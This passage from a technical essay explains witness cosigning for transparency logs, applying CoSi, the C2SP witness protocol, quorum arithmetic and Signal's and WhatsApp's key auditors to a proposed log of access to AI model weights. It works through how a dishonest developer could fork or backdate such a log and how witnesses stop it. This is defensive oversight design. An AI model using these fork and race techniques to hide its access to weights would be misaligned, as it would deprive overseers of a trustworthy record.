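Gossip can only detect a split view after a delay. With a weekly exchange, a director may rely on a false history for seven days, or longer if someone posts late, which is ample time for a copy of the weights to leave the company. Daily automatic exchanges would shorten the delay to about a day, but directors would still accept each tree head before comparing it. Reversing that order requires independent parties to check and cosign each tree head before the directors accept it.

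## How a witness checks and cosigns a log

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) introduced the CoSi protocol in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. An authority, such as a log operator, sends every statement to a group of independent witnesses before publishing it, and a client accepts the statement only if enough witnesses have signed it. To get a false statement accepted, someone who steals the authority's key must either steal many witnesses' keys too or show the statement to honest witnesses, who can expose it.

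Clients can check witnesses' cosignatures without contacting anyone, whereas gossip requires them to exchange tree heads with other checkers. A developer could block that exchange for a director on the company network. If the developer withheld the cosignatures instead, the director's software would reject the tree head. As with gossip, the developer must not control the source of the keys or the director's computer.

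### One signature from thousands of witnesses

Syta and colleagues wanted a signature from thousands of witnesses to be about as small and as quick to check as a signature from one. They used Schnorr signatures, which work in a mathematical group with a public element G. Anyone can compute G^x from a number x, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from G^x to x. Each witness i keeps a secret key xᵢ and publishes Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. To sign a statement S, the witnesses pass messages up and down a branching network with the authority at the top:

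1. The authority announces a new round.
2. Each witness picks a fresh random secret vᵢ and sends G^vᵢ upwards. Witnesses along the way multiply these values together, so the authority ends up with a single product V.
3. The authority computes a challenge, c = H( V ‖ S ), and sends c and S downwards.
4. Each witness answers with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ. Witnesses along the way add the answers up into a single number r.

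The signature is the pair (c, r). A client multiplies the witnesses' public keys into one key X and computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel out and leave V, so the client can check that H(V ‖ S) equals c. If some witnesses were offline, the signature identifies them and the client leaves their keys out of X.

On a test network with a 200-millisecond round trip between any two witnesses, 8,192 witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses running on 32 physical machines. A collective signature was normally less than 100 bytes, whereas 8,192 separate signatures of 64 bytes would total about half a megabyte. However, separate signatures were faster in small groups and became impractical only beyond about 256 witnesses.

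### Why witnesses now sign separately

A weight-access log is unlikely to have more than a few dozen witnesses, so it would gain little from CoSi's compression. It would also take on CoSi's weaknesses. In the basic design, a witness that drops out mid-round forces the authority to start again.

The collective signature also turned out to be insecure. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019), co-written by Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, describes practical attacks on CoSi, which nobody had proved secure. Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues made the attack much faster in *On the (in)security of ROS*. The authority opens about 256 simultaneous signing rounds with an honest witness and collects the witness's commitments. It then chooses its challenges so that it can combine the witness's answers into a signature on a statement the witness never saw. A closely related forgery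 takes seconds on an ordinary computer. In a log, the authority is the operator, so the developer could forge the signatures meant to restrain it.

The 2019 paper offered a replacement that has a security proof and let 16,384 signers sign in about two seconds, so security alone is no reason to give up collective signatures. Sigsum, a project that runs minimal public logs for signed software checksums, objected instead that CoSi's authority controls the list of witnesses. In Sigsum's early design, each witness signs on its own, and the people who rely on the log decide whose signatures count. A director could then count the audit firm's witness and ignore one that the developer recommended.

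### What the log sends and what comes back

Current witnesses use the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, published by C2SP, a community project that maintains cryptographic specifications. In this protocol, a witness is a web service with a name and a public key. It has a list of the logs it serves and their public keys, and for each log it needs to store only the latest tree head it cosigned. Debian's *SIGSUM-WITNESS(1)* describes a simple witness program that serves a single log and needs only its own private key, the log's public key and a file for its record.

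The log contacts the witness whenever it wants a cosignature. The specification's sample request looks like this, with the hashes and signatures shortened and notes added on the right:

```
old 20852014                              entries when the witness last cosigned
PlRNCrwH...  (and three more hashes)      consistency proof

(blank line)
example.com/behind-the-sofa               name of the log
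20852163                                  entries now
CsUYapGG...                               root hash now

(blank line)
— example.com/behind-the-sofa Az3grlgt... log's signature (one of two)
```

The log has grown by 149 entries. The four proof hashes are only illustrative, since a valid proof between trees of these sizes has 18 hashes. The protocol allows up to 63, which is enough for any log that could exist in practice.

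A companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, shows a witness's signature on the same tree head:

```
— witness.example.com/w1 jWbPPwAAAABkGFDL...
```

The first 16 characters after the witness's name encode a four-byte identifier for its key and an eight-byte time, 12:25:47 UTC on 20 March 2023. The signature follows. It covers the time as well as the log's name, size and root hash, so nobody can change the time later without the witness's key.

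The toy log from earlier shows what the witness does between request and reply. Suppose it cosigned the 14:00 tree head, with six entries and root 42. After the AI agent opens the weights at 16:30, the developer sends the old size (6), the hashes 19, 55 and 24, and the new signed tree head, with eight entries and root 88. The witness then:

1. finds the log's name on its list and verifies the signature on the tree head with the log's public key
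2. checks that the old size matches its own record, which is also 6
3. combines 19 and 55 to get 42, the root it remembers, and then uses all three hashes to get 88
4. replaces its record with "eight entries, root 88"
5. signs the new tree head with the current time and returns the cosignature.

The witness receives no entries at any point. It works entirely from sizes and hashes.

### When the witness refuses

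Now suppose the developer also wants a cosignature for the board's tree, which leaves out the 11:20 copy and has seven entries and root 32. The witness will refuse every version of the request:

| What the developer sends | Reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The board's tree head under a new log name | 404 Not Found | The name isn't on the witness's list |
| The tree head signed with an unregistered key | 403 Forbidden | No signature matches a key the witness trusts for this log |
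| Old size 8, new size 7 | 400 Bad Request | The old size is larger than the new one |
| Old size 6, new size 7 | 409 Conflict, with the number 8 | The witness last cosigned eight entries |
| Old size 8, new size 8, after one more event | 409 Conflict | The sizes match but the roots differ |
| Old size 8, new size 9, after two more events | 422 Unprocessable Entity | No valid consistency proof exists |

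If the developer had submitted the board's tree first, the witness would have cosigned that tree and refused the security team's. The witness holds the developer to whichever history it received first, even if that history is false.

A witness can refuse a log for innocent reasons. It returns a 403 if the log changed its signing key without telling the witness, and a 404 if the witness hasn't added the log to its list yet. But a developer could also ask the witness to list a second log under another name, then show the board that log instead. Checkers should therefore record the log's exact name along with its public key, and reject tree heads that carry any other name.

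When a witness refuses a request from an honest log, the most common reason is probably a 409 after a lost reply. In correspondence with Dahlberg (2024), Hayden Blauzvern described how a request can time out after the witness has already verified and saved the new tree head. The log's record then puts the witness at six entries when it is at eight. The 409 reply contains the right number, so the log can build a new proof and try again with one extra call. Dahlberg said Sigsum planned to collect cosignatures in batches every five to ten seconds, a delay that few readers of a weight-access log would notice.

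If the log's signature is valid but the proof isn't, the protocol lets the witness keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct. A witness for a weight-access log should always keep it. The checkers' next step depends on rules they have agreed in advance.

### Saving before signing

The witness must save its new record before it replies. If it replied first and crashed before saving, it would restart with a record of six entries, even though it had already sent out a signature on eight. The developer could then submit a different history that began with the same six entries, and the witness would sign it. If the witness crashes after saving but before replying, the log only has to resend its request.

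The witness must also check and save in one indivisible step. Otherwise, as the specification describes, overlapping requests can move its record backwards. Suppose the record stands at six entries. Request A presents a log of seven entries and request B a log of eight, and the witness finds both consistent with its record. It saves eight for B and returns a cosignature, then saves seven for A. It would now accept a different eighth entry, perhaps one that replaced the AI agent's access with a routine backup.

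A dishonest developer could exploit this flaw. If the witness's record held the 10:30 tree head, with four entries, the developer could send the witness the board's tree and the security team's tree at the same time. Both trees extend the first four entries, so a witness that checked both before saving either would cosign both. Witness software should lock its record for a log while it handles a request from that log.

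Restoring a witness from a backup can cause the same failure, because the witness loses its record of everything it signed after the backup was made. Something similar happened to Venafi's log in 2017. Before the witness signs again, its operator should ask the checkers for the newest tree head that bears the witness's cosignature.

### What a cosignature asserts

According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's cosignature on a tree head means that, at the given time, this was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for that log. It doesn't mean that the entries are true, that anyone approved the actions they record, or that the log is complete. A witness would cosign the tree whether or not engineer B's unapproved copy had been logged.

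Sigsum's developers debated whether a single cosignature is a claim about the log. In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, Möller argued that it describes the witness's state, since it shows only that the witness has seen this tree and could detect a later contradiction. Dahlberg held that it is a claim about the log. Möller (2022) replied that two cosignatures from the same witness do amount to such a claim, because every entry in the smaller tree must still be in the larger one. A checker with only one cosignature has to assume that it might be the witness's first.

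After Sigsum added timestamps, Möller described a cosignature as three claims: the witness has seen the log publish this tree, it is the latest tree the witness has seen from that log, and it includes every entry the witness has ever cosigned. I find this reading the most useful for a weight-access log because it shows what happens when a witness joins late. If an audit firm's witness starts work in June, its first cosignature does not protect against a rewrite in May. The firm should either start with the log's first entry or ask checkers for their oldest saved tree heads and demand a consistency proof from each one to the current tree head.

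A cosignature's timestamp helps with problems that a consistency proof can't catch. A director who rejects any tree head without a cosignature from the past day can't be shown last week's log as if it were current. A log with no new entries can meet this rule by resubmitting the same tree head for a fresh timestamp. Timestamps also help expose backdated entries, because each saved tree head carries an independent date.

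The log can record the date of the developer's official midnight tree head in the signed time field of the ML-DSA-44 signature format, which *Transparency Log Checkpoints* recommends. The developer should not put the date in an extra line of text, because signatures in this format don't cover extra lines, so anyone could alter the date. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* allows such lines but discourages them.

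Some witnesses could promise more. Syta and colleagues suggested that witnesses check statements for errors when this is quick, and give separate signatures for "seen" and "validated". C2SP allows additional statements, for example that the witness also keeps a full copy of the log. Each pairing of a key with a signature format must always stand for the same set of statements, which the witness's operator explains to checkers separately. An audit firm that both witnesses a log and reviews its entries should use a different key for each job, so that nobody mistakes a routine cosignature for an audit opinion.

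### The unfinished part: monitors

A cosignature helps a director only if someone who reads the entries sees the same tree. Möller gave the extreme case, where clients and monitors rely on entirely different witnesses. Suppose the board trusts only witness 1 and the security team trusts only witness 2. The developer sends root 32 to witness 1 and root 88 to witness 2. Both witnesses follow the protocol and each cosigns a consistent history, but the board and the security team still see different trees. To prevent this, they need witnesses in common, and how many depends on how many cosignatures each requires.

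Möller also suggested making the log commit to a tree head before the requesting witness's identity is revealed. That could work if witnesses fetched tree heads anonymously. In the current protocol, the log contacts the witness, so the witness's identity is always available to the log.

Even with shared witnesses, a monitor can fall behind. Suppose the developer adds the backdated approval of engineer B's copy as entry 9, obtains a cosignature and shows the result to the board, while the security team keeps receiving yesterday's eight entries and their valid cosignature. The two trees don't conflict, but the board is relying on an entry that the security team has had no chance to challenge.

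*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* says a log must not be able to separate monitors from other users, either by splitting the tree or by serving monitors a stale view, but lists how to prevent this as an open problem. One possibility is for monitors to obtain more cosignatures than other users do. Some logs could collect the extra cosignatures in the background. Others might need witnesses to deal with monitors directly, which would add to the burden of running a witness.

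A small group of checkers can mostly close the gap themselves. The security team can apply a stricter age limit than the board, perhaps one hour instead of one day, and raise an alarm when the log fails to meet it. Its software can also submit any genuine signed tree head to a witness with an old size of zero. The witness will answer 409 and give the number of entries in the log when it last cosigned. If that number were nine, the security team would know that an entry was missing from its copy. Directors who are shown a tree head should also wait until the security team has read the log up to that point before they rely on any entry in it.

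### Protecting the witness's key

Anyone who steals a witness's private key can cosign a false history without its operator knowing. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* points out that such misuse is harder to detect than misuse of a log's key, because witnesses don't store a history of the tree heads they signed. A witness for a weight-access log could easily store this history. If it cosigned every ten minutes, keeping each tree head with both signatures would take about 260 MB a year. A cosigned tree head missing from the witness's archive would then suggest that its key had been stolen.

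Test witnesses protect their keys in fairly ordinary ways. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes software keys on an encrypted disk that staff unlock by hand when the machine starts. Google's test witnesses keep their keys encrypted in a cloud secret store, according to transparency.dev. Even if a witness kept its key in an ordinary hardware security module, an intruder on the attached computer could get a false history signed.

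*Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a USB device that fixes this weakness for logs by signing a tree head only if it extends the last one it signed. Signing takes about 0.7 seconds. The device can't protect against someone with physical access who copies its memory and later restores the old contents. Möller had not yet built a version for witnesses, which would need a separate record for each log and would have to be faster to serve many logs. The delay would hardly matter for a witness that serves only one company's log.

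In a cloud-based prototype, Google's key service generates and holds the witness's key, so the witness's operator never has a copy. Only an approved version of the witness software can use the key, and it must run on a processor that can attest to the software it is running. Checkers then have to trust Google and the chip maker AMD instead of the operator, so this design would be a poor choice for a log kept by Google or by a developer closely tied to it.

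A key that must last for years needs a backup in case of fire or hardware failure. *Sketch of tkey apps for signing keys with backup* proposes encrypting one signing key to several devices. But each device would have its own memory, so a spare that had been in a safe since March would have no record of what the main device signed in April and could sign a conflicting history. It may be safer to give the replacement witness a new key, which the checkers add to their lists after comparing it in person.

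### Signature algorithms and how to change them

C2SP defines two kinds of cosignature. The older uses Ed25519, a compact and widely used scheme, and the newer uses ML-DSA-44, which C2SP recommends for new deployments.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Secure against quantum computers | No | Yes |
| Signature covers the witness's name | No | Yes |

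A large enough quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from the public key. transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains that this would make witnesses useless, because anyone with such a machine could forge any cosignature on any tree head. Google aims to move to quantum-resistant schemes by 2029, and its test witnesses already return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures. The hashes are in much less danger, since the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit hash would still take about 2^128 steps, far too many to be practical.

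ML-DSA-44 signatures are larger than Ed25519 signatures, which is a serious problem for websites because they send signatures with every new connection. Ten ML-DSA-44 cosignatures on a weight-access log's tree head take up only about 24 KB, a trivial amount for a director who fetches one tree head a week, so a new log has no reason to start with Ed25519.

Sigsum originally allowed only Ed25519 and SHA-256, on the grounds that a choice of algorithms makes protocols more complex and less secure. That is reasonable, but a regulator might need to rely on a weight-access log ten years after an incident, so the algorithms may have to change. C2SP now allows this. Each signature carries an identifier derived from the signer's name, algorithm and public key, and software ignores signatures it doesn't recognise. A witness can therefore sign with both an old and a new key while checkers update their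 software. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a test witness with public keys for two signature algorithms and a plan to replace its keys every year.

The checkers need to stop accepting the old algorithm after a set date. Otherwise a forger could ignore the new one and produce only old-style cosignatures. The forger could also put false dates on them, so old tree heads would lose their value as evidence of when an entry was made.

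If a log started with Ed25519, its developer can protect the existing entries by getting an ML-DSA-44 cosignature on the latest tree head before Ed25519 is broken. That one cosignature covers every earlier entry, because the root hash depends on all of them, but it doesn't prove when the log reached each earlier size. To preserve that evidence, the developer can first add the old cosigned tree heads to the log as entries. The new cosignature then shows that they existed before anyone could have forged them.

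## How many witnesses are needed and how many must sign

A director's software needs a fixed rule for when a tree head has enough cosignatures. The rule specifies n, the number of witnesses the checkers recognise, and k, the quorum that must sign. Its strength also depends on f, the number of those witnesses that would sign two conflicting trees, and the checkers can only estimate f. Such a witness counts as dishonest here even if its operator is innocent and the cause is a stolen key or a restored backup.

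To fork the log between the board and the security team, the developer needs k cosignatures on root 32 and another k on root 88. Only n witnesses exist, so at least 2k − n of them must sign both trees. An honest witness won't, so the fork is impossible if

2k − n > f

If this condition fails, the developer can show one tree to half of the honest witnesses and the other tree to the rest, while the dishonest witnesses sign both.

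Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. The log still reaches its quorum if

k ≤ n − f

A value of k can satisfy both conditions only if n is greater than 3f, a standard limit in distributed systems theory. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) gives the smallest safe quorum as (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which is the first inequality solved for k.

| Rule | Fewest witnesses that must sign both trees | Dishonest witnesses it withstands without a fork | Missing witnesses it withstands without a halt |
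|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3-of-4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With 3-of-3, the rule that the messaging service Signal uses, any one witness can halt the log. Adding a fourth witness while still requiring three signatures fixes that but makes a fork easier. Extra witnesses weaken the protection against forks unless k, the number of required signatures, rises too. Under 5-of-9, the developer needs one dishonest witness to create a fork, but under 5-of-10 it needs none, because it can show each tree to a different group of five honest witnesses.

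### Möller's minimum quorums

Möller (2023) showed how to choose k without estimating f. The log can't run with fewer than k honest witnesses if the others refuse to sign, so k honest witnesses should also be enough to prevent a fork. With the other n − k dishonest, the first inequality becomes 2k − n > n − k, or k > 2n/3. The first two columns below are Möller's table, and the other two follow from the inequalities.

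| Witnesses (n) | Minimum quorum (k) | Dishonest witnesses withstood | Missing witnesses withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

A log needs at least four witnesses to lose one safely. Möller gives 5-of-8 as an example of a quorum that is too small. If five witnesses are honest, the developer can show one tree to two of them and a different tree to the other three. The three dishonest witnesses sign both trees, which then have five and six cosignatures. If six are honest, each tree can still get five. A fork is impossible only if at least seven are honest.

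A simple majority of witnesses may not prevent a split view. In January 2025, Dahlberg suggested an 8-of-15 rule for a Sigsum log. Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could fork the log without detection. The attacker would show each of the two trees to a different group of seven honest witnesses, and the compromised witness would sign both, giving each tree the required eight cosignatures. Möller's minimum would require 11 of the 15 witnesses to sign.

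Möller still accepted 8-of-15 as a reasonable starting point. The witnesses were similar devices, and the easiest attack was probably through their software updates. Such an attack could compromise all of them as easily as one, in which case no quorum would help.

Dahlberg answered that the rule was for users verifying software, and that a monitor should behave differently. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) is an IETF draft design in which the issuers of web certificates run their own logs. It recommends that a monitor check the tree heads of every cosigner that any user trusts, even if users need only one of them. In the 8-of-15 attack, such a monitor would find seven honest witnesses on a different tree.

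The security team could do this for a weight-access log through the ordinary witness protocol. Its software would send every witness the latest signed tree head, with a consistency proof computed from the team's own copy of the entries. A witness that had cosigned the board's seven entries would reject the proof. This would reveal the fork, but perhaps only after a director had relied on the board's version.

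### The founding analysis

In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues published the founding analysis of witness quorums for logs. In their protocol, the log broadcasts each new tree head to all the witnesses. The witnesses that are online check it much as today's witnesses do, but they store it without signing it.

Clients ask the witnesses for their most recent tree heads, which the witnesses sign on request. A client accepts any tree head that at least Q witnesses return and moves to the newest one it has accepted. If no tree head meets this threshold, the client asks again.

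The paper's overlap lemma writes the number of witnesses as N = VF + 1, where F is the number of dishonest ones and V sets how rare they are. The quorum is

Q = (V + 1)F/2 + 1

Two quorums then contain N + F + 1 signatures, so at least F + 1 witnesses must have signed both tree heads, and at least one of those is honest. In the earlier notation, Q is (n + f + 1)/2, the same minimum that Cachin and Tackmann give. With N = 3F + 1, Q is 2F + 1.

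The uptime theorem covers witnesses that are sometimes offline and permanently miss the tree heads sent in the meantime. If each honest witness is online a fraction U of the time, about U × N are online at any moment. Up to F of those may ignore the client, and Q must remain, so

U ≥ (Q + F)/N

With N = 3F + 1, this requires every honest witness to be online all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues considered that unrealistic, so their simulations assumed a smaller share of dishonest witnesses.

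The theorem also treats the average number of witnesses online as guaranteed, which is risky in a small group. Seven witnesses with 90% uptime have 6.3 online on average, but if their outages are independent, fewer than five are online about 2.6% of the time.

The paper simulated three settings. The first, which it calls "aggressive", represents logs of many kinds sharing a few witnesses. The other two represent logs of messaging keys and logs of website certificates.

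| | Aggressive | Messaging keys | Website certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Clients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Witnesses | 25 | 97 | 25 |
| Dishonest witnesses allowed | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Quorum | 16 | 55 | 15 |
| Minimum uptime | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| Time for a tree head to reach a quorum | 3.06 s | 0.30 s | 0.48 s |
| Time for a client to collect it | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
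| Recent tree heads requested per log | 16 | 10 | 4 |

The last row gives the number of recent tree heads a client had to request from each witness to find, for half of the logs, one that a quorum had cosigned. The client had to request several because different witnesses had missed different tree heads.

Nearly all the delay came from the network, where each message took 100 milliseconds. The aggressive setting took three seconds because too few witnesses were online at the first attempt and the log had to repeat its request. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that a system with low uptime needs more witnesses. A weight-access log that needs a new tree head every hour can keep trying for several minutes.

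### When the board and the regulator trust different lists

The paper's guarantee against split views holds only between parties that use the same set of witnesses. A board and a regulator might choose different ones. Suppose that the board requires k₁ cosignatures from its list, the regulator requires k₂ from its own, and the two lists together contain N different witnesses. By the same counting as before, at least k₁ + k₂ − N witnesses must sign both trees, so a fork is impossible if

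k₁ + k₂ − N > f

Only dishonest witnesses on both lists count towards f, because a witness on one list can't help to deceive the other party.

Suppose each party requires four cosignatures from a list of five. Either rule alone withstands two dishonest witnesses, but the protection between the parties depends on how far the lists overlap:

| Witnesses on both lists | Different witnesses in total (N) | Fewest that must sign both trees | Dishonest witnesses withstood |
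|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | 8 or more | 0 | No protection |

If the lists have no witness in common, no quorum helps, even if every witness is honest.

Each server in the XRP Ledger, a payment network, chooses which other servers to trust and waits for 80% of them to agree. The designers first thought that any two servers' lists should share about 20% of their members, but *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (2017) reports that a later analysis put the minimum above 40%. The inequality gives the same result for lists of equal size with no dishonest members.

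If a fifth of each list may be dishonest, the inequality requires an overlap of more than 60%. *Analysis of the XRP Ledger Consensus Protocol* (Chase and MacBrough, 2018) gives the same figure for a proposed replacement protocol but finds that the existing one needs more than 90%. The existing protocol probably needs more overlap because an honest XRP server can switch to another branch of the history, while an honest witness never does. *Security Analysis of Ripple Consensus* (2020) constructs cases in which the network forks even though its lists meet the official overlap condition.

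*Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) concludes that each party's trust assumptions must be compatible with everyone else's, which limits its freedom to choose them. The easiest way to ensure compatibility is for all the checkers to adopt the same witness list and quorum. Sigsum now distributes such rules under fixed names. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, explains that the contents of a named policy should never change, and that a new set of witnesses gets a new name. Two directors can then compare rules by comparing names, provided they got the rules from a trustworthy source.

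Merging lists automatically is less reliable. XRP Ledger's *Configure Validator List Threshold* describes servers that use only the validators found on more than half of the published lists they follow. With two lists, the default threshold drops to one, so a validator on either list qualifies. If a board and a regulator merged their lists this way, they would need a larger quorum because the combined list would be longer.

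Two parties that insist on separate witness lists could both require a cosignature from the same witness, such as an audit firm. If that witness is honest, the log can't fork between them, even if every other witness is dishonest. But that witness could also halt the log for both parties by refusing to sign.

The security team can use a stricter rule than the board with the same list of witnesses. Suppose the board requires five of seven cosignatures and the security team expects all seven. To satisfy both rules, a fork needs at least five dishonest witnesses who sign both trees, instead of the three needed if both rules required five. With three, the developer could still deceive the board, but the security team's tree would be two cosignatures short, and the team would know to investigate.

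The inequality also applies when the witness list changes. If the checkers replace one witness under a 5-of-7 rule, the old and new lists together contain eight witnesses. Until everyone has switched, the rule tolerates one dishonest witness instead of two. If they replace two at once, it tolerates none. Checkers should therefore replace witnesses one at a time and confirm that everyone has the new list before making the next change.

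### Counting organisations instead of keys

An organisation that holds three witness keys can sign a false tree three times, so checkers must count its signatures as one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a similar flaw in sigstore-go, a library that verifies signed software. Users could require evidence from several logs, but the library didn't check that each piece came from a different log, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement.

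Chrome's certificate policy avoids a similar problem by requiring promises from several logs run by at least two different operators. Stellar, another payment network, groups machines by owner. Stellar's *Decentralization, double time* describes a rule that requires agreement from five of seven organisations and counts an organisation only when two of its machines agree. The grouping depends partly on the operators' honesty, since Stellar asks them to label all their machines with the same domain name.

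An audit firm with three witness machines could use a similar rule. If each machine keeps its own record, the firm's cosignature should count only when two machines have signed, because any two pairs chosen from the three share at least one machine. If one signature were enough, the developer could get different machines to sign different trees, even if all three were honest.

Separate organisations can also fail together. Sigsum's first production policy relied on witnesses from three companies, Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg lists their shared parent company as a weakness. Messeri (2017), in *Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days*, recorded four ways certificate log operators should differ: corporate ownership, exposure to governments, software, and infrastructure, including the staff who can access it.

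Witnesses that share an owner, a host, software or a jurisdiction can fail together, which can raise f, the number of dishonest or compromised witnesses, for a weight-access log. A parent company could order all its subsidiaries to sign. An administrator at a shared cloud host might be able to steal several keys, and a malicious software update could take over every witness that installs it. A government could compel all the witnesses in its jurisdiction to hand over their keys.

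In such cases, Cachin and Tackmann replace the single number f with a list of groups that might fail together. For each group, any two quorums must share at least one witness outside it, and at least one quorum must be able to form without its members.

Suppose witnesses A, B and C in a 5-of-7 set run on the same cloud. Someone who controls the cloud could obtain cosignatures from A to E on root 32, and from A, B, C, F and G on root 88. Both roots would then have the required five cosignatures, even though the organisations running the witnesses looked independent on paper. An outage at the cloud would leave only four witnesses and halt the log. If the checkers counted A, B and C as one and required four of the resulting five groups, neither root would have enough cosignatures, and the log could continue during the outage.

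The two kinds of failure don't always go together. In a guide to choosing validators, Stellar gives the example of an earthquake that cuts power to every data centre in a region. That would take the witnesses there offline without making any of them sign a false tree. Checkers should therefore estimate separately how many witnesses might sign two trees and how many might be unavailable at once.

### The cost of a stricter quorum

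Requiring more cosignatures makes a fork harder but a halt more likely. The table shows how long a log would go without a quorum each year if every witness were online 99% of the time and their outages were independent.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses withstood | Time without a quorum each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0 | 2.6 hours |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 11 days |
| 3-of-4 | 1 | 5 hours |
| 5-of-7 | 2 | 18 minutes |
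| 6-of-7 | 4 | 18 hours |
| 7-of-7 | 6 | 25 days |

One of Sigsum's test policies uses 2-of-3 for reliability, which is reasonable for a test but lets one dishonest witness fork the log.

A halt in cosigning does less damage to a weight-access log than to a service that needs a cosignature before it can act. The developer can keep adding entries, and directors can still verify every tree head they accepted earlier, even if the witnesses have since shut down. The directors only have to wait for a new cosigned tree head. If they check the log once a quarter, they could easily tolerate 18 hours a year without a quorum, so 6-of-7 may suit the log better than Möller's minimum of 5-of-7.

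Long halts are more dangerous because they create pressure to relax the rule. If two witnesses in a 6-of-7 set go offline for a month, the developer might propose accepting four cosignatures until they return. One dishonest witness could then fork the log, whereas the original rule could withstand four. A developer that wanted a fork could try to cause such an outage, perhaps by ending a contract with a witness or blocking its connection. The checkers should replace the missing witnesses and keep the quorum at six.

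## What existing company-run logs with outside witnesses show

The existing systems most similar to a witnessed weight-access log are run by messaging companies. Signal and WhatsApp each keep a log of their users' encryption keys, and outside organisations check and sign its history. A company could read messages meant for a user by handing out a false key for that user, so each company runs a log meant to keep its own conduct in check, as an AI developer would. Both companies call the outside organisations auditors, but these auditors act as witnesses and do some extra checks.

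### Signal's three auditors

Before Bob can message Alice on Signal, his phone has to ask Signal's server for her public key. Until Signal launched automatic key verification in August 2026, he could detect a false key only by comparing a long "safety number" with Alice in person or over another channel. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares the feature's log to a post office ledger with an index. One tree records every change in order, and a second kind of tree lets an app find Alice's entry without reading the whole log.

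Signal's app accepts the log only with signatures from three auditors. The security firm Trail of Bits runs one and says that Signal itself and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, run the other two. Yen names only the two outside firms. If Signal were the attacker, it would sign both histories itself, but either outside firm could block the split view by refusing to sign the second history.

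A witness that follows the C2SP protocol receives only sizes and hashes, whereas Signal's auditors process every change to the log. Signal cryptographically disguises the phone numbers, usernames and keys before sending them to the auditors. Each auditor applies each change to its own copy of the trees and confirms that the change added one entry and altered nothing else. Signal's *key-transparency-auditor*, a reference program that other auditors may use, keeps a condensed copy with just enough data to check the next change.

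Trail of Bits wrote its own program from the specification, so a mistake in Signal's version won't automatically be in both. The program has only about 1,500 lines of code, but the libraries it depends on have about 800,000, according to the Lib.rs catalogue entry *signal-auditor* (2025). An audit firm or a regulator could afford to write a checker of that size for a weight-access log, though it would inherit any flaws in the libraries it used.

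Nobody pays Trail of Bits for this work, so Signal can't threaten to withhold a fee, though an unpaid volunteer may also find it easier to stop. The firm publishes its public key and its signing policy, which is to sign only one consistent history. It promises to announce on its blog if it resets its auditor's memory or changes its key. Witnesses for a weight-access log should make the same promise and, like Trail of Bits, publish the notice where checkers can see it without going through the log operator.

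### What a seven-day window permits

Signal's app requires the newest tree head to belong to a history that all three auditors have endorsed within the last seven days, but it doesn't require their signatures on that tree head itself. Trail of Bits concludes that a malicious server could keep up a split view for at most a week before apps began to show warnings.

Suppose the witnesses for the toy weight-access log last signed the 10:30 tree head, which has four entries and root 19. The board's seven entries and the security team's eight both begin with those four. Under Signal's rule, the developer could show root 32 to the board and root 88 to the security team for the next seven days without asking any witness to sign either.

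The window probably exists to keep the service usable. Signal needs all three signatures, so without the window, a brief outage at one auditor would trigger warnings on phones around the world. A weight-access log needs it less, since its directors can wait for fresh cosignatures. A director's software should therefore require a full set of cosignatures on the exact tree head it displays, and separately limit how old they can be.

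The warning is also weak. The app shows the same message, that verification is "currently unavailable", whether it can't verify the log or has found an unexpected key. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists several innocent causes, including a contact's new phone number and a wrongly set clock, and says a missing status doesn't mean someone has compromised the chat. It advises users to compare safety numbers instead. Users can also switch the feature off.

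If a split view affected many users, enough of them might compare what they saw for someone to recognise an attack. A lone director who saw such a message on the developer's own portal would probably ring the developer's help desk. Software for a weight-access log should distinguish missing cosignatures from conflicting ones and send the details to someone outside the company.

### How Cloudflare checks WhatsApp's log

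Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's key log since September 2024. As Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe it, WhatsApp gathers key changes into numbered batches called epochs. Each epoch carries its number, the previous root hash and the new one. Cloudflare then makes two checks at different times:

1. **Uniqueness.** WhatsApp sends each new epoch to Cloudflare, which confirms that the number follows the last one and that it hasn't seen the root hash before. It then signs the epoch with the time. WhatsApp can't get a second signature for a different epoch 1001.
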